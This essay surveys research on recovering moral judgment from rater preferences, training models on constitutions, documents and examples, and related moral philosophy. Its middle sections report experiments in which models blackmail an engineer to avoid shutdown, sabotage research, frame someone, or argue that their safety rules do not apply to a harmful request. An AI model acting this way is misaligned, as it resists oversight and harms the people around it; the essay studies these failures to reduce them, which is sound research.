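When a list of principles fails to reproduce a rater's choice, the rater may have made a judgment that nobody put into words. The rater may also have made a mistake or had no real preference, or the researchers may have missed a principle that would have reproduced the choice.

Agreement between raters limits how many choices anyone could recover. Clifford and colleagues don't compare their results with such a figure, but Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed on about 63% of the pairs they both judged in 2022. Suppose that any two raters agree this often, and that a judge doesn't know which rater made a choice. The limit then depends on how the disagreement is spread:

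- If raters split in the same proportion on every pair, the split must be about 75.5 to 24.5, because 0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63. A judge who always picked the more popular answer would be right 75.5% of the time.
- If all raters agree on 26% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, two raters again agree 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 63% of the time. But now the best possible judge is right only 63% of the time.

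A reconstruction accuracy of 65% would therefore be about ten points below the limit in the first case and slightly more than any judge could expect in the second. The same score could mean that the list misses a lot or that there is nothing left to find.

Weak principles account for some of the loss. The majority vote improved from 60.7% to 64.6% after refinement, even though the raters' choices were the same. Better methods may recover more.

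Researchers could isolate unstated judgment by looking for choices that the same rater repeats weeks later, that a reward model predicts correctly on new pairs, and that even good lists of principles fail to recover. Checking that raters repeat their choices is important because some give very different scores to identical answers. None of these studies selected choices this way, so the size of the gap is not an estimate of how much moral judgment goes unstated.

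The recovered choices can also depend on unstated judgment, because an AI judge relies on intuitions from its training text to decide what counts as cruel. If it gets the case right, reconstruction accuracy rises, even though the listed principles only partly determined the choice.

### What raters do when principles conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often a fixed list of 21 principles settled a choice. The principles came from an earlier project on writing a constitution with public input. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged separately for each principle whether it favored one answer or neither. The pairs came from the harmlessness half of Bai and colleagues' dataset and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another collection of safety comparisons.

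The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. In the rest, either the relevant principles agreed or none of the 21 favored either answer.

Even when the principles agreed on an answer, raters chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Bai and colleagues' data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Nobody had asked the raters to follow these principles, and GPT-4o may have misapplied them. A rater who consistently objected to something the 21 principles don't cover would also count as arbitrary by this measure.

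Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on the choices in Bai and colleagues' data. The models went against the agreed principles in about 22% of cases, less often than the raters did. Training tends to average out random slips, so some of the raters' departures from the principles were probably slips. The models' departures could be consistent judgments that they learned from the raters, or the models' own errors.

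To see how raters resolved conflicts between principles, the researchers counted how often each principle won against each of the others. They then weighted the principles with the formula that the Bradley–Terry model applies to answers. In Bai and colleagues' data, raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave the least to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, which makes sense because they were comparing answers for harm. No principle won all of its conflicts, so a strict ranking would not reproduce all the choices. But raters who all followed one ranking could also produce this result if they made occasional mistakes.

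The next table shows the share of principle pairs that AI models ranked in the opposite order from the raters. A random ranking would reverse about 50% of the pairs.

| Model | Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models the researchers trained | 14% and 21% | 16% and 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |

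The reward models learned much of how the raters set priorities, although nobody gave them the principles or a ranking of them. This is good evidence that choices can convey how to weigh considerations, which a plain list of principles leaves out.

But the priorities didn't carry over to language models tuned with those reward models. On Bai and colleagues' data, a tuned Llama model differed from the raters on 71% of principle pairs, up from 69% before tuning, and a Mistral model went from 39% to 44%. Buyl and colleagues asked these models which of two answers they preferred, so the result doesn't show whether tuning changed the priorities in what they wrote. All the models are much less capable than current ones.

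### Can moral judgment be written down at all?

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, connects these findings to an old problem in the theory of interpretation. A clearly worded principle can still leave open which features of a case matter. Adding principles can't fully solve this, because somebody has to interpret the new ones too.

The philosopher John McDowell made a stronger claim in "Virtue and Reason" (1979), arguing that nobody can codify what a morally good person knows. However carefully someone writes the rules, a case will eventually come up in which a good person can see that following them mechanically would be wrong. On his view, good people rely on a trained sensitivity to situations and don't deduce their verdicts from a formula.

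Jonathan Dancy, who defended a related view in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), gave a reason why rules might always fail. The same fact can count in favor of an act in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you had stolen it from the library. If this is true of moral reasons in general, better rules for weighing principles won't be enough, because whether a fact counts for or against an act depends on the case.

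Preference data contain many reversals of this kind. Movva and colleagues found that a flippant joke made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely to win in Bai and colleagues' data. This doesn't prove Dancy right, because the datasets had different raters and prompts, and a longer principle could allow jokes only in informal settings.

Generalists, who think morality rests on principles, give the same reply about the book. They say the correct principle was always to return things to their rightful owner, and that it holds in both cases. The refined lists improved in a similar way, by adding exceptions. McDowell would presumably answer that there will always be more exceptions to add.

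Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued further for generalism in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn words like "right" and "cruel" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases and mostly understand one another. This would be inexplicable if the cases had nothing in common that a finite mind could pick up, so there must be a pattern, even if nobody has stated it. A defender of McDowell can reply that perhaps only people who already share certain moral concerns can see the pattern, and that no description free of moral terms would capture it.

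Reconstruction experiments can't settle this dispute, because McDowell and Dancy were writing about good moral judgment, and raters' choices include mistakes and prejudices. But a reward model that reliably predicted moral choices in unfamiliar cases would give generalists some support, because its weights are a finite set of numbers that capture the pattern. It would be weaker evidence against McDowell, since the model starts from a language model trained on the writing of people who already had moral concepts.

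Even if a set of choices follows a pattern, people might not be able to read that pattern as rules. Clifford and colleagues proved that a decision tree, which works through a series of if-then questions, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 endpoints, even though the rule is just to count the votes and pick the winner. So a judgment that seems to need endless exceptions may have no underlying rule, or it may have a simple one that nobody has written in the right form.

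## When do written principles teach a model more than examples do?

An incomplete list of principles can still help in training, because examples are incomplete too. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, using conversations in which it did so. Each conversation looked sensible, but the model then asked for clarification all the time, even when somebody typed "What is 1+1?". The examples fitted the rule "always ask" just as well as "ask when the request is unclear".

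A written principle can state which rule the developer means. In 2026, several teams tested whether such principles improve a model's behavior in situations its examples don't cover. The principles helped most when they explained examples the model also received, and least when other examples contradicted them. All of these teams trained language models on documents and sample conversations. None trained a reward model on raters' choices, so the results are only indirectly relevant to preference data.

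### Good conduct with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a serious fault in its Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers used three tests in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

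The researchers first trained the model on examples of good conduct. Claude responded to thousands of scenarios much like the tests, an AI judge kept the responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave, and the researchers trained the model on about 10,000 of these. Although every example showed the right decision, the rate fell only to 15%.

Next, they changed how Claude produced the examples. They instructed it to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and work openly within the rules, then deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still had to avoid the bait, but it now tended to discuss its values and obligations in its visible answer. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

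| Added training data | Rate of harmful acts |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct (30 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words) | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning (about 29 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same kind of data (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

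The amount of data doesn't explain the difference between 15% and 3%, because the results were similar when both datasets had 8,000 conversations. But the examples written under the extra instructions showed better conduct as well as better reasoning. In one example written without those instructions, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system and does nothing more. In one written with them, it refuses to falsify performance data, then plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. A cleaner test would remove the reasons from the reasoned examples and keep the actions unchanged.

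The researchers also tried selecting examples with their preference model (Anthropic's name for the reward model it used in RLHF), which worked even less well than using the AI judge. They think the preference model was a poor guide to appropriate behavior in such scenarios. That is plausible, because the great majority of Anthropic's harmlessness training data at the time came from ordinary chats, in which the assistant had no tools and couldn't act on its own. A reward model can't learn much about situations its raters hardly ever saw. The comparison is weaker evidence about intuitions and rules in general, because the judge's instructions specified exactly which act to look for.

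### Advice about somebody else's dilemma

In the most efficient dataset, which didn't resemble the tests, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses act without waiting for human approval because attacks now move faster than the analysts. Claude declines to name a threshold, says the decision belongs to people who know the grid, and suggests allowing quick automatic action only where it is easy to reverse. Three million tokens of such conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples modeled on the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior.

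For each example in this dataset, Claude drafted a dilemma based on part of Anthropic's constitution, revised it to make it more realistic, and answered it under instructions to follow the constitution. It then reread the conversation next to the relevant passage and rewrote the answer to fit the passage better. Leaving out the revision of the dilemmas made little difference (2% harmful acts), but leaving out the rewrite of the answers raised the rate of harmful acts to 19%, almost as high as with no added data.

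This complicates the claim that reasons are what matter. Advice about a dilemma consists largely of reasons, so the unrevised answers presumably contained many, yet the model learned almost nothing from them. The content of the reasons must matter a great deal. The rewriting may also have changed what Claude advised, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of changing the reasons.

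Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model without matching examples, using documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, followed only by general chat data. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested a similar idea with much less success. Researchers trained a model on 230,000 documents in which an AI faces a choice, behaves well, and has a reason for rejecting the alternative. The documents improved the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, but after training on math, code and other reasoning tasks, the model did no better than usual on tests that required it to act. A model trained on documents about badly behaved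 AIs did about equally well on those tests. OpenAI left out all other safety training, so the model saw no separate examples of good conduct to reinforce the documents. The documents also described particular choices, whereas many of Anthropic's discussed the principles themselves. Either difference could explain the result.

### One set of cheeses, two reasons

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) combined documents with examples. Its simplest experiment used conversations in which a model states its taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone with these tastes might value things that are cheap and easy to get, favor anything American, or just like cream cheese.

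The researchers wrote two model specs that listed the same cheese preferences but explained them differently, one by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of a small Llama model on documents discussing each spec, then trained both copies on identical cheese conversations. When the researchers asked about other subjects, the model trained on the affordability spec preferred more affordable art, transportation and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained only on the documents showed the values less strongly.

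Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models. They wanted to know whether the stated reason changes what a model learns from the cheese examples, or whether documents praising America simply make a model more pro-American. They therefore calculated

extra effect = (effect of the documents with cheese training) − (effect of the documents without it)

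The extra effect is positive if the documents change how the model generalizes from the examples, and zero if they act on their own. Among the 12 combinations of model and value, it was clearly positive in six, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. It appeared in Llama only for the pro-American value and in a Mistral model only for affordability. Baines and colleagues had to recreate some of the materials and trained each version once, so this isn't a precise replication. The results suggest that a stated reason can influence what a model learns from examples, but not reliably.

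### Reasons that teach and reasons that report

The researchers made up the cheese preferences and then wrote two explanations for them, one that the cheeses were affordable and one that they were American, so neither explanation described anyone's actual reasons. Even if a real person had made the choices, the two explanations could not both have been complete. Both still worked for teaching the model, at least in the original experiment, because each showed how to extend the same choices to new cases.

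A rater's rationale, by contrast, is supposed to report why the rater made a choice, and the experiments with swapped photographs and swapped AI answers show that people can confidently give the wrong reason. The Qwen researchers treated rationales as reports worth reproducing when they rewarded a judge for finding the same faults as the raters. Kutasov, Li and their colleagues had no such reports to match, and they evaluated their explanations by how the trained model behaved.

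A false explanation of a choice can therefore still teach a model something useful. Suppose a rater compares the two openings for the eulogy and picks the fond story about the father's driving because it is longer, but writes that the drinking joke "would humiliate the family". A model that learns from this explanation may avoid humiliating jokes in answers of any length, whereas the true reason would have taught it to write more. An honest explanation can also give a model little help with the next case, as when a rater writes, "I can't say why, but the first answer feels cruel."

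The experiments on choice blindness are a good reason not to treat rationales as evidence of how raters decide, but they don't show that explanations are useless to a model. If an explanation helps a model learn, that doesn't show it captured anyone's judgment. A developer who adds a reason to a set of choices has decided how those choices should generalize, which is useful for teaching a known principle. But if the developer wants to preserve a distinction that raters follow but can't state, such as the one between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, a plausible explanation could lead the model away from it.

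### Rules, explanations and subrules

Li and colleagues also tested whether a spec should explain its rules or just contain more of them. They wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third broke each rule into many subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and they used the same amount of training data for all three. They then trained two Qwen models on each spec, first with documents and then with examples that included written reasoning.

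Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful behavior in tests like Anthropic's. The clearest difference was in policy misuse, the researchers' term for when a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

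A rule against helping people cause serious harm leaves open what counts as serious. A subrule can settle the cases its writer thought of. Explaining what the rule is meant to protect may also help with cases the writer didn't think of. People seemed to rely on this kind of purpose when they judged exceptions to the invented rule about cannonballing into the pool.

But the explanation must be relevant to the case. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) compared three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model. All three contained the same five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. The first constitution gave no reason for the rules, and the second said they applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived them from American interests, saying the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the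 world trusting American AI.

After teaching the model each constitution, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems. All three versions ended up about equally harmful. Of their harmful answers, 92% began with an argument that the model's rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. This percentage varied little with the reason the constitution gave.

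The tests were very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Li and colleagues'. Khursheed and colleagues directly rewarded the model for breaking a rule, which is a much harsher test than an unfamiliar situation. Their reason also gave little guidance in particular cases, since concern for America's reputation doesn't help anyone decide whether a shiv is dangerous. They used one fairly small model and taught it each constitution only once, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

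### Can more examples replace the words?

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues used a spec that explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They trained models on documents about this spec and then on short conversations consistent with it. The rate of harmful acts fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rate only to 48% and 14%.

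The gap depended on the number of conversations, which Li and colleagues varied from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. The documents helped at every size, and with them Qwen2.5 needed about one fortieth as many conversations to reach a given result. But in Qwen3, enough conversations with written reasoning nearly matched the results with documents. Both approaches were then close to zero harmful acts, so the test was too easy to separate them. The researchers warn that the documents may not add much in larger training runs with extensive reasoning. The Qwen3 conversations contained explanations, though, so the result doesn't show that bare examples would do the same.

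Google DeepMind's researchers tried both methods on a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. Sample conversations improved its behavior on all four of their safety tests. Documents helped on most of the tests and often improved results further when combined with conversations, but the team spent weeks getting them to work at all. Early versions of the model could list their intended traits but didn't yet show them reliably in conversation. The documents that worked best also explained how to trade one trait off against another and when not to follow a trait, although the team didn't test whether this was why they worked better.

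### When examples contradict the words

Baines and colleagues compared the influence of written descriptions and examples in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. The clerk can pick the cheapest crew or follow a Charter, which has rules about qualifications and about giving work to crews that have had less of it. The researchers trained a model on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, then on 8,192 sample assignments for which both methods give the same answer. In later cases where the two methods gave different answers, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time.

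The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk picked the cheapest crew in violation of the Charter. The model trained on this mixture followed the Charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, its answers about the Charter were about as accurate and as supportive of the rules as before.

The result is less alarming than the 2% figure suggests, because those 164 cases were the only examples that distinguished the two methods. All the relevant evidence from the examples therefore pointed one way, whereas preference data contain choices on both sides of most principles. Still, the result shows that a few clear demonstrations can override a large amount of text, and that asking a model about its principles is a poor way to detect this.

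Documents did better in a more realistic test. Baines and colleagues repeated Li's experiment on harmful acts with Qwen2.5, replacing 2% of the sample conversations with bad ones. With the documents, this raised the rate of harmful acts from 6% to 31%. Without them, the rate with the same bad examples was 65%. The documents lowered the rate at every share of bad examples they tested. But once 20% of the examples were bad, the rate was 67% even with the documents, the same as for a model trained on neither the documents nor the sample conversations. Unrelated training can also undo what documents teach. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used documents to teach a model compassion for animals, and the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following.

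Documents may teach partly through the examples they contain. Two of the Charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but decided none of the sample assignments. The documents raised the largest model's rate of following these clauses from 19% to 53%, but the improvement shrank when the researchers replaced worked cases of the clauses with general descriptions.

### Rewarding good arguments

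If good reasons improve a model's conduct, a developer might reward the reasons directly. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this with a small Gemma model. They took 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfill both duties in each. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism, and wrote eight competing arguments each time. It then compared these arguments in pairs, and reinforcement learning made arguments like the winners more likely.

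The model judged arguments reasonably well. On a separate set of arguments that people had rated, it agreed with the raters in 78.5% of the cases where its verdict didn't depend on which argument came first. But after training, its moral judgments improved in only one respect.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options appear in reverse order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
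| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but it was no better at resisting a one-sided story and slightly worse at interpreting fables. It also used "must" and "should" much more often and gave less space to concessions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will accept the easiest premise available, which is usually the one the user supplied.

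The changes in framing and fables are small, and the researchers trained only one size of model, once per version of the method. But two variations of the training gave broadly similar results, and a check using a larger model confirmed that the trained model accepted users' framing more often. A developer who tested only for consistency would have thought the training had succeeded.

The contrast with Anthropic's experiment probably comes from how each experiment controlled the verdict. Kutasov and colleagues kept only examples in which the assistant had acted well, so the reasoning always led to conduct they approved of. In the tournament of arguments, the logic program confirmed that the duties conflicted, but nothing checked which duty should take priority. A persuasive case for a bad decision could therefore be rewarded as much as one for a good decision. The Qwen judge received no reward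 for good reasons if its verdict was wrong.

### Mature explanations, ordinary choices

Models can also produce fluent moral explanations easily. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz and the trolley problem, and collected more than 600 responses. AI judges sorted the explanations into Kohlberg's six stages of moral development and placed 86% in stages 5 and 6, which appeal to abstract principles such as human rights. Only about a fifth of human adults reason mainly at those stages, while about half reason mainly at stage 4, which emphasizes rules and social order. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher did not significantly change the results.

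Some models gave these lofty explanations for choices that the researchers associated with stage 3 or 4. Kasat and colleagues call this moral decoupling. It was strongest in three medium-sized models, including GPT-OSS-120B, and weakest in large models trained for reasoning. Across all the models, explanations and choices were still fairly closely related, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match).

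Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and reasons from any stage can support either stealing the drug for Heinz's wife or refusing to steal it. Assigning a stage to the choice itself requires a further assumption, so some of the apparent gaps may come from the scoring. Kasat and colleagues suspect that tuning teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning because raters reward it, but the type of training had no significant effect on the stages in their data.

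Reblitz-Richardson's test of OLMo-3 gives more direct evidence of a gap between moral judgment and behavior, because it compared the model's judgment of each case with what the model did in it. Kutasov and colleagues guarded against this kind of gap by scoring their models on whether they committed blackmail or sabotage, regardless of how well the models explained themselves.

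## Should a judgment that nobody can justify shape a model?

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he dug some of his late father's ashes into his vegetable bed and has been eating the tomatoes. His father left no instructions, nobody else knows, and the tomatoes are safe. He asks whether he did anything wrong. One answer says no, since he harmed nobody. The other, equally long and kind, says he shouldn't have done it and suggests scattering the rest of the ashes somewhere else. A rater marks the first answer as worse. When the developer asks why, the rater writes that she can't explain it, but it isn't right to tell him it was fine.

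If enough raters choose as she did, a reward model can learn the pattern. Whether a developer should let the model learn it is a moral question, and measuring what the model has learned won't answer that question. Her choice might express knowledge that she can't put into words, or it might just be squeamishness.

### Knowing more than we can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called this kind of knowledge tacit. People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few can say how they do it. Polanyi also used the example of cycling. To stay upright, a cyclist steers into each wobble along a curve that gets tighter at lower speeds. Hardly any cyclists could state this rule, and knowing it wouldn't keep a beginner from falling off.

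If moral judgment is partly a skill like this, a developer who discards every unexplained choice will lose knowledge along with prejudice. McDowell's argument that nobody can codify moral knowledge also supports this conclusion. *Moral Experience* describes the related view that people learn moral facts from particular situations and can make judgments that go beyond what abstract principles capture.

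Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, supports this optimism with research on how people learn. He argues that intuitions come from a flexible learning system rather than fixed reflexes. His main illustration, as Greene (2017) retells it in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, is a fictional defense lawyer who has strong evidence but senses that she is losing the jury, though at first she could not have said what was going wrong. She drops her usual detached style, speaks with conviction, and wins. Real chess experts similarly see a good move at once and never consider the bad ones that tempt weaker players.

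Like Stanley and colleagues, Railton thinks people may be right to condemn Julie and Mark for the risk they took. He adds that people can respond to such a danger without being able to name it. In a 2016 lecture that Blumenthal-Barby describes in *In Defense of Intuition*, he suggested that unexplained verdicts about trolley cases may reflect how much we would trust a person who acted that way. He has relied partly on informal polls of students, so this is more of a hypothesis than a finding. But it would explain the rater's reaction, since she may have sensed that somebody who puts his father's ashes on the tomatoes without a second thought might be careless about other things he owes people.

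Greene accepts that intuitions can be learned and intelligent, but thinks we trust them far too much. A good intuition needs experience with a representative range of cases and feedback that rewards the right things. He illustrates what can go wrong with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Researchers let it eat until it wants no more, then return it to the lever, and under some conditions it keeps pressing. A taboo on mixing the dead with food could persist in the same way. It may once have protected people from disease, and it may still produce a strong reaction when the remains are sterile ash.

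Feedback is the harder condition to meet. Someone who mistakes a stranger for a friend finds out when the stranger turns around, and a chess player who misjudges a position loses the game. A person with mistaken views about ashes gets no comparable correction. The rater has probably learned from other people's approval and disapproval, so she may know very precisely what her neighbors would think without knowing whether they are right. Greene expects intuitions to be a fairly good guide to getting along within a group, but a poor one when groups with different values disagree.

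Defenders of intuition can reply that nobody has an independent check on moral principles either. If lacking one disqualified a judgment, it would also disqualify the principle that harmless acts are never wrong. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* takes a middle position, arguing that even if a sophisticated learning process produces our intuitions, philosophers who appeal to them still need to give some reason to trust them. That demand is reasonable, and a developer could meet it without any rationale from the rater, just as an excellent record can be a reason to trust a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis.

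### Explaining a judgment away

A debunking argument explains where a belief came from to show that it doesn't deserve trust. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) makes one against many common moral intuitions. He suggests that people who no longer accept Christian authority on abortion or suicide may keep the reactions they learned from parents and teachers who did. Other reactions are much older. For most of human history, people could kill only at close range, so we evolved a strong aversion to hitting and pushing but none to throwing switches.

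Singer thinks this explains why most people would divert a trolley to save five people but would not push a man in front of it. He cites brain scans by Greene's group, in which areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" harms such as pushing. The minority who approved of pushing also took longer to decide, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference that one way of killing was available a million years ago and the other only recently.

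The same reasoning could apply to the tomatoes. Herodotus writes that the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, and they refused at any price. He then asked members of an Indian people who ate their dead fathers what it would take to burn the bodies instead, and they were horrified. Each group would have been just as sure of the opposite view if it had grown up in the other's place.

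Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, replies that the brain scans and the evolutionary story add nothing to Singer's argument. The argument needs the premise that closeness makes no moral difference, which no scan can establish, so Singer has to rely on a moral intuition of his own. Anyone who shares that intuition can discount the reaction to pushing without knowing anything about the brain. Someone who doesn't share it has little reason to discount the reaction after learning that it is emotional or ancient, because our capacity to reason about numbers of lives has an evolutionary history too.

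Singer anticipates part of this by accepting that "five deaths are worse than one" may itself be an intuition. He thinks it is a rational one, though, because evolution gave us little reason to care impartially about strangers. Berker finds it hard to believe that evolution had no influence on such a judgment. He adds that judgments based on totals could also miss something, for example by treating people as containers of well-being.

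Berker also doubts that people are responding to closeness. Singer mentions a case in which a switch sends the trolley around a loop, where a large man's body will stop it before it reaches the five. The man is a means of saving them, yet Singer reports that most people approve of flipping the switch. Still, Cushman and colleagues found that people respond to intention as well as contact, and intention is much less obviously irrelevant than contact.

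Debunking works best when people already agree that a feature shouldn't matter. A developer could show raters versions of the story of the ashes with small changes. If raters judged the man more harshly when he had a foreign name, hardly any of them would defend the difference, and the developer should discount it. A harsher judgment when his father had asked to be buried beside his wife would be a response to something most people think matters. Raters don't have to write rationales for this test. But it can't settle the original case, because someone who thinks human remains deserve special treatment won't agree that eating the tomatoes is irrelevant.

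### What do people affected by a model deserve to hear?

Even a correct judgment may be a poor basis for treating people in a certain way if nobody can tell them why. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that when citizens use state power over one another on basic political questions, they owe each other public reasons, which people with different religions and philosophies could reasonably accept. "It feels wrong to me" is not a public reason, because it gives someone who feels differently nothing to consider or dispute.

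Rawls had laws and constitutions in mind. The man with the tomatoes can close the chat window, so it would be a stretch to say the chatbot has coerced him. The demand is much stronger if the same model helps decide who keeps custody of a child or whose posts a website removes, because an unexplained aversion could then seriously harm someone who would have no way to challenge it.

One reply is that we already accept decisions by people who give no reasons. Voters mark a secret ballot, and in many countries jurors don't explain their verdict. We expect a justification of the procedure instead. This reply is good but incomplete. Juries work within published laws and hear arguments from both sides before deciding, and in many cases a higher court can overturn a conviction. Raters' choices have no such protections unless a developer builds them.

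Another reply is that a public reason doesn't have to be the one that moved the rater. If she reacts to the tomatoes without knowing why, and somebody else later finds a good argument that we owe the dead some respect, the developer can use that argument to justify her judgment even though she couldn't. But language models can produce a respectable argument for almost anything, so a reason should count only if the developer is willing to apply it to other cases, including ones where it leads to an unwelcome result.

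### Letting judgments and principles correct each other

Rawls also proposed a method that gives unexplained judgments an important role without making them final. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951), he said people should test moral principles against "considered judgments." To make one, a judge must know the facts and have no personal stake in the verdict. The judge must also feel certain of it, and other competent judges must reach the same judgment in similar cases.

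Rawls also required that the judge not reach the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles. A verdict reached by applying a principle can't fairly test that principle. He wrote that a considered judgment gives no reasons and only states a "felt preference" in view of the facts. By this standard, the rater's failure to explain her choice doesn't disqualify it, but consulting the developer's constitution to decide would, at least as a test of that constitution.

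Few raters would meet Rawls's other conditions. He required that a judge have nothing to lose by the judgment, which excludes raters who risk losing work for disagreeing with a reviewer. He also excluded hypothetical cases, which would rule out invented prompts. Finally, he expected a competent judge to look for reasons on both sides, so he would accept a judgment from a rater who looked for a reason and found none, but not from one who refused to look.

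The next step in Rawls's procedure resembles inverse constitutional AI. He wanted principles, stated in ordinary language, that would lead any competent person to the same verdicts case by case, though he didn't claim they described what had caused the judgments. The lists that Clifford and colleagues tested fell far short of reproducing verdicts this way, but Rawls would also have excluded many of the raters' choices beforehand.

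In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called the goal reflective equilibrium. People reach it by revising their judgments and principles until the two agree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains. In the narrow version, they look for principles that fit their initial judgments, with only minor corrections to those judgments. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares this to writing a grammar of how somebody already speaks. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, people also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant knowledge from fields such as psychology, and any of their judgments may turn out to be wrong.

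In the tomato case, the rater could begin with the principle that an act isn't wrong if it harms nobody. Suppose a son promises his dying father to play a certain song at the grave but never bothers, and nobody finds out. If she thinks he did something wrong, she has a reason to doubt the principle that has nothing to do with disgust. She could replace it with one about respecting the dead. Now suppose a family buries ashes under an apple tree as a memorial and eats the apples every fall. If she finds this touching, respect for the dead can't simply mean keeping remains away from food. She might decide that the tree honors the dead in a way the vegetable bed doesn't, or that she had no good objection to the tomatoes.

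Training only on choices leaves out part of this process, because it provides no principle for overruling a judgment that conflicts with everything else the raters believe. Training only on a constitution has the opposite fault, because it includes no judgments about cases that could reveal a bad principle. Extracting principles from choices fits the principles to the choices but doesn't correct the choices. A developer who wanted both kinds of correction could look for cases in which raters repeatedly choose against a principle, ask people to consider whether the principle or the judgments should change, and revise the constitution or the training data accordingly. Some raters would have to work without seeing the constitution so that their choices could test it.

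Singer rejects the method. He argues that a moral theory is supposed to tell us what to do, and that it might be right even if it contradicted all our intuitions. Unlike scientific observations, which are evidence about the world, intuitions may be evidence only about how we were raised. The wide version avoids this problem by letting us reject any intuition, but Singer thinks it then hardly constrains a theory at all. Defenders can answer that a judgment open to revision can still carry weight, just as a scientist may doubt one measurement without ignoring measurements in general.

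Philosophers also disagree about which judgments to admit. Rawls would discard those that people make with hesitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that this could remove the very judgments a person needs. For example, someone with far-right views might have only a faint sense that equality matters, and Rawls's rule would discard it before reflection began. Bai and colleagues similarly dropped the comparisons in which raters had the weakest preferences.

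Reflective equilibrium is usually a method for one person, who can notice when two of her own beliefs conflict. A preference dataset combines choices by many people, and there may be no one who agrees with all of them. When two patterns in the data conflict, somebody has to decide whose judgment to override.

### It depends on what the rater is there to do

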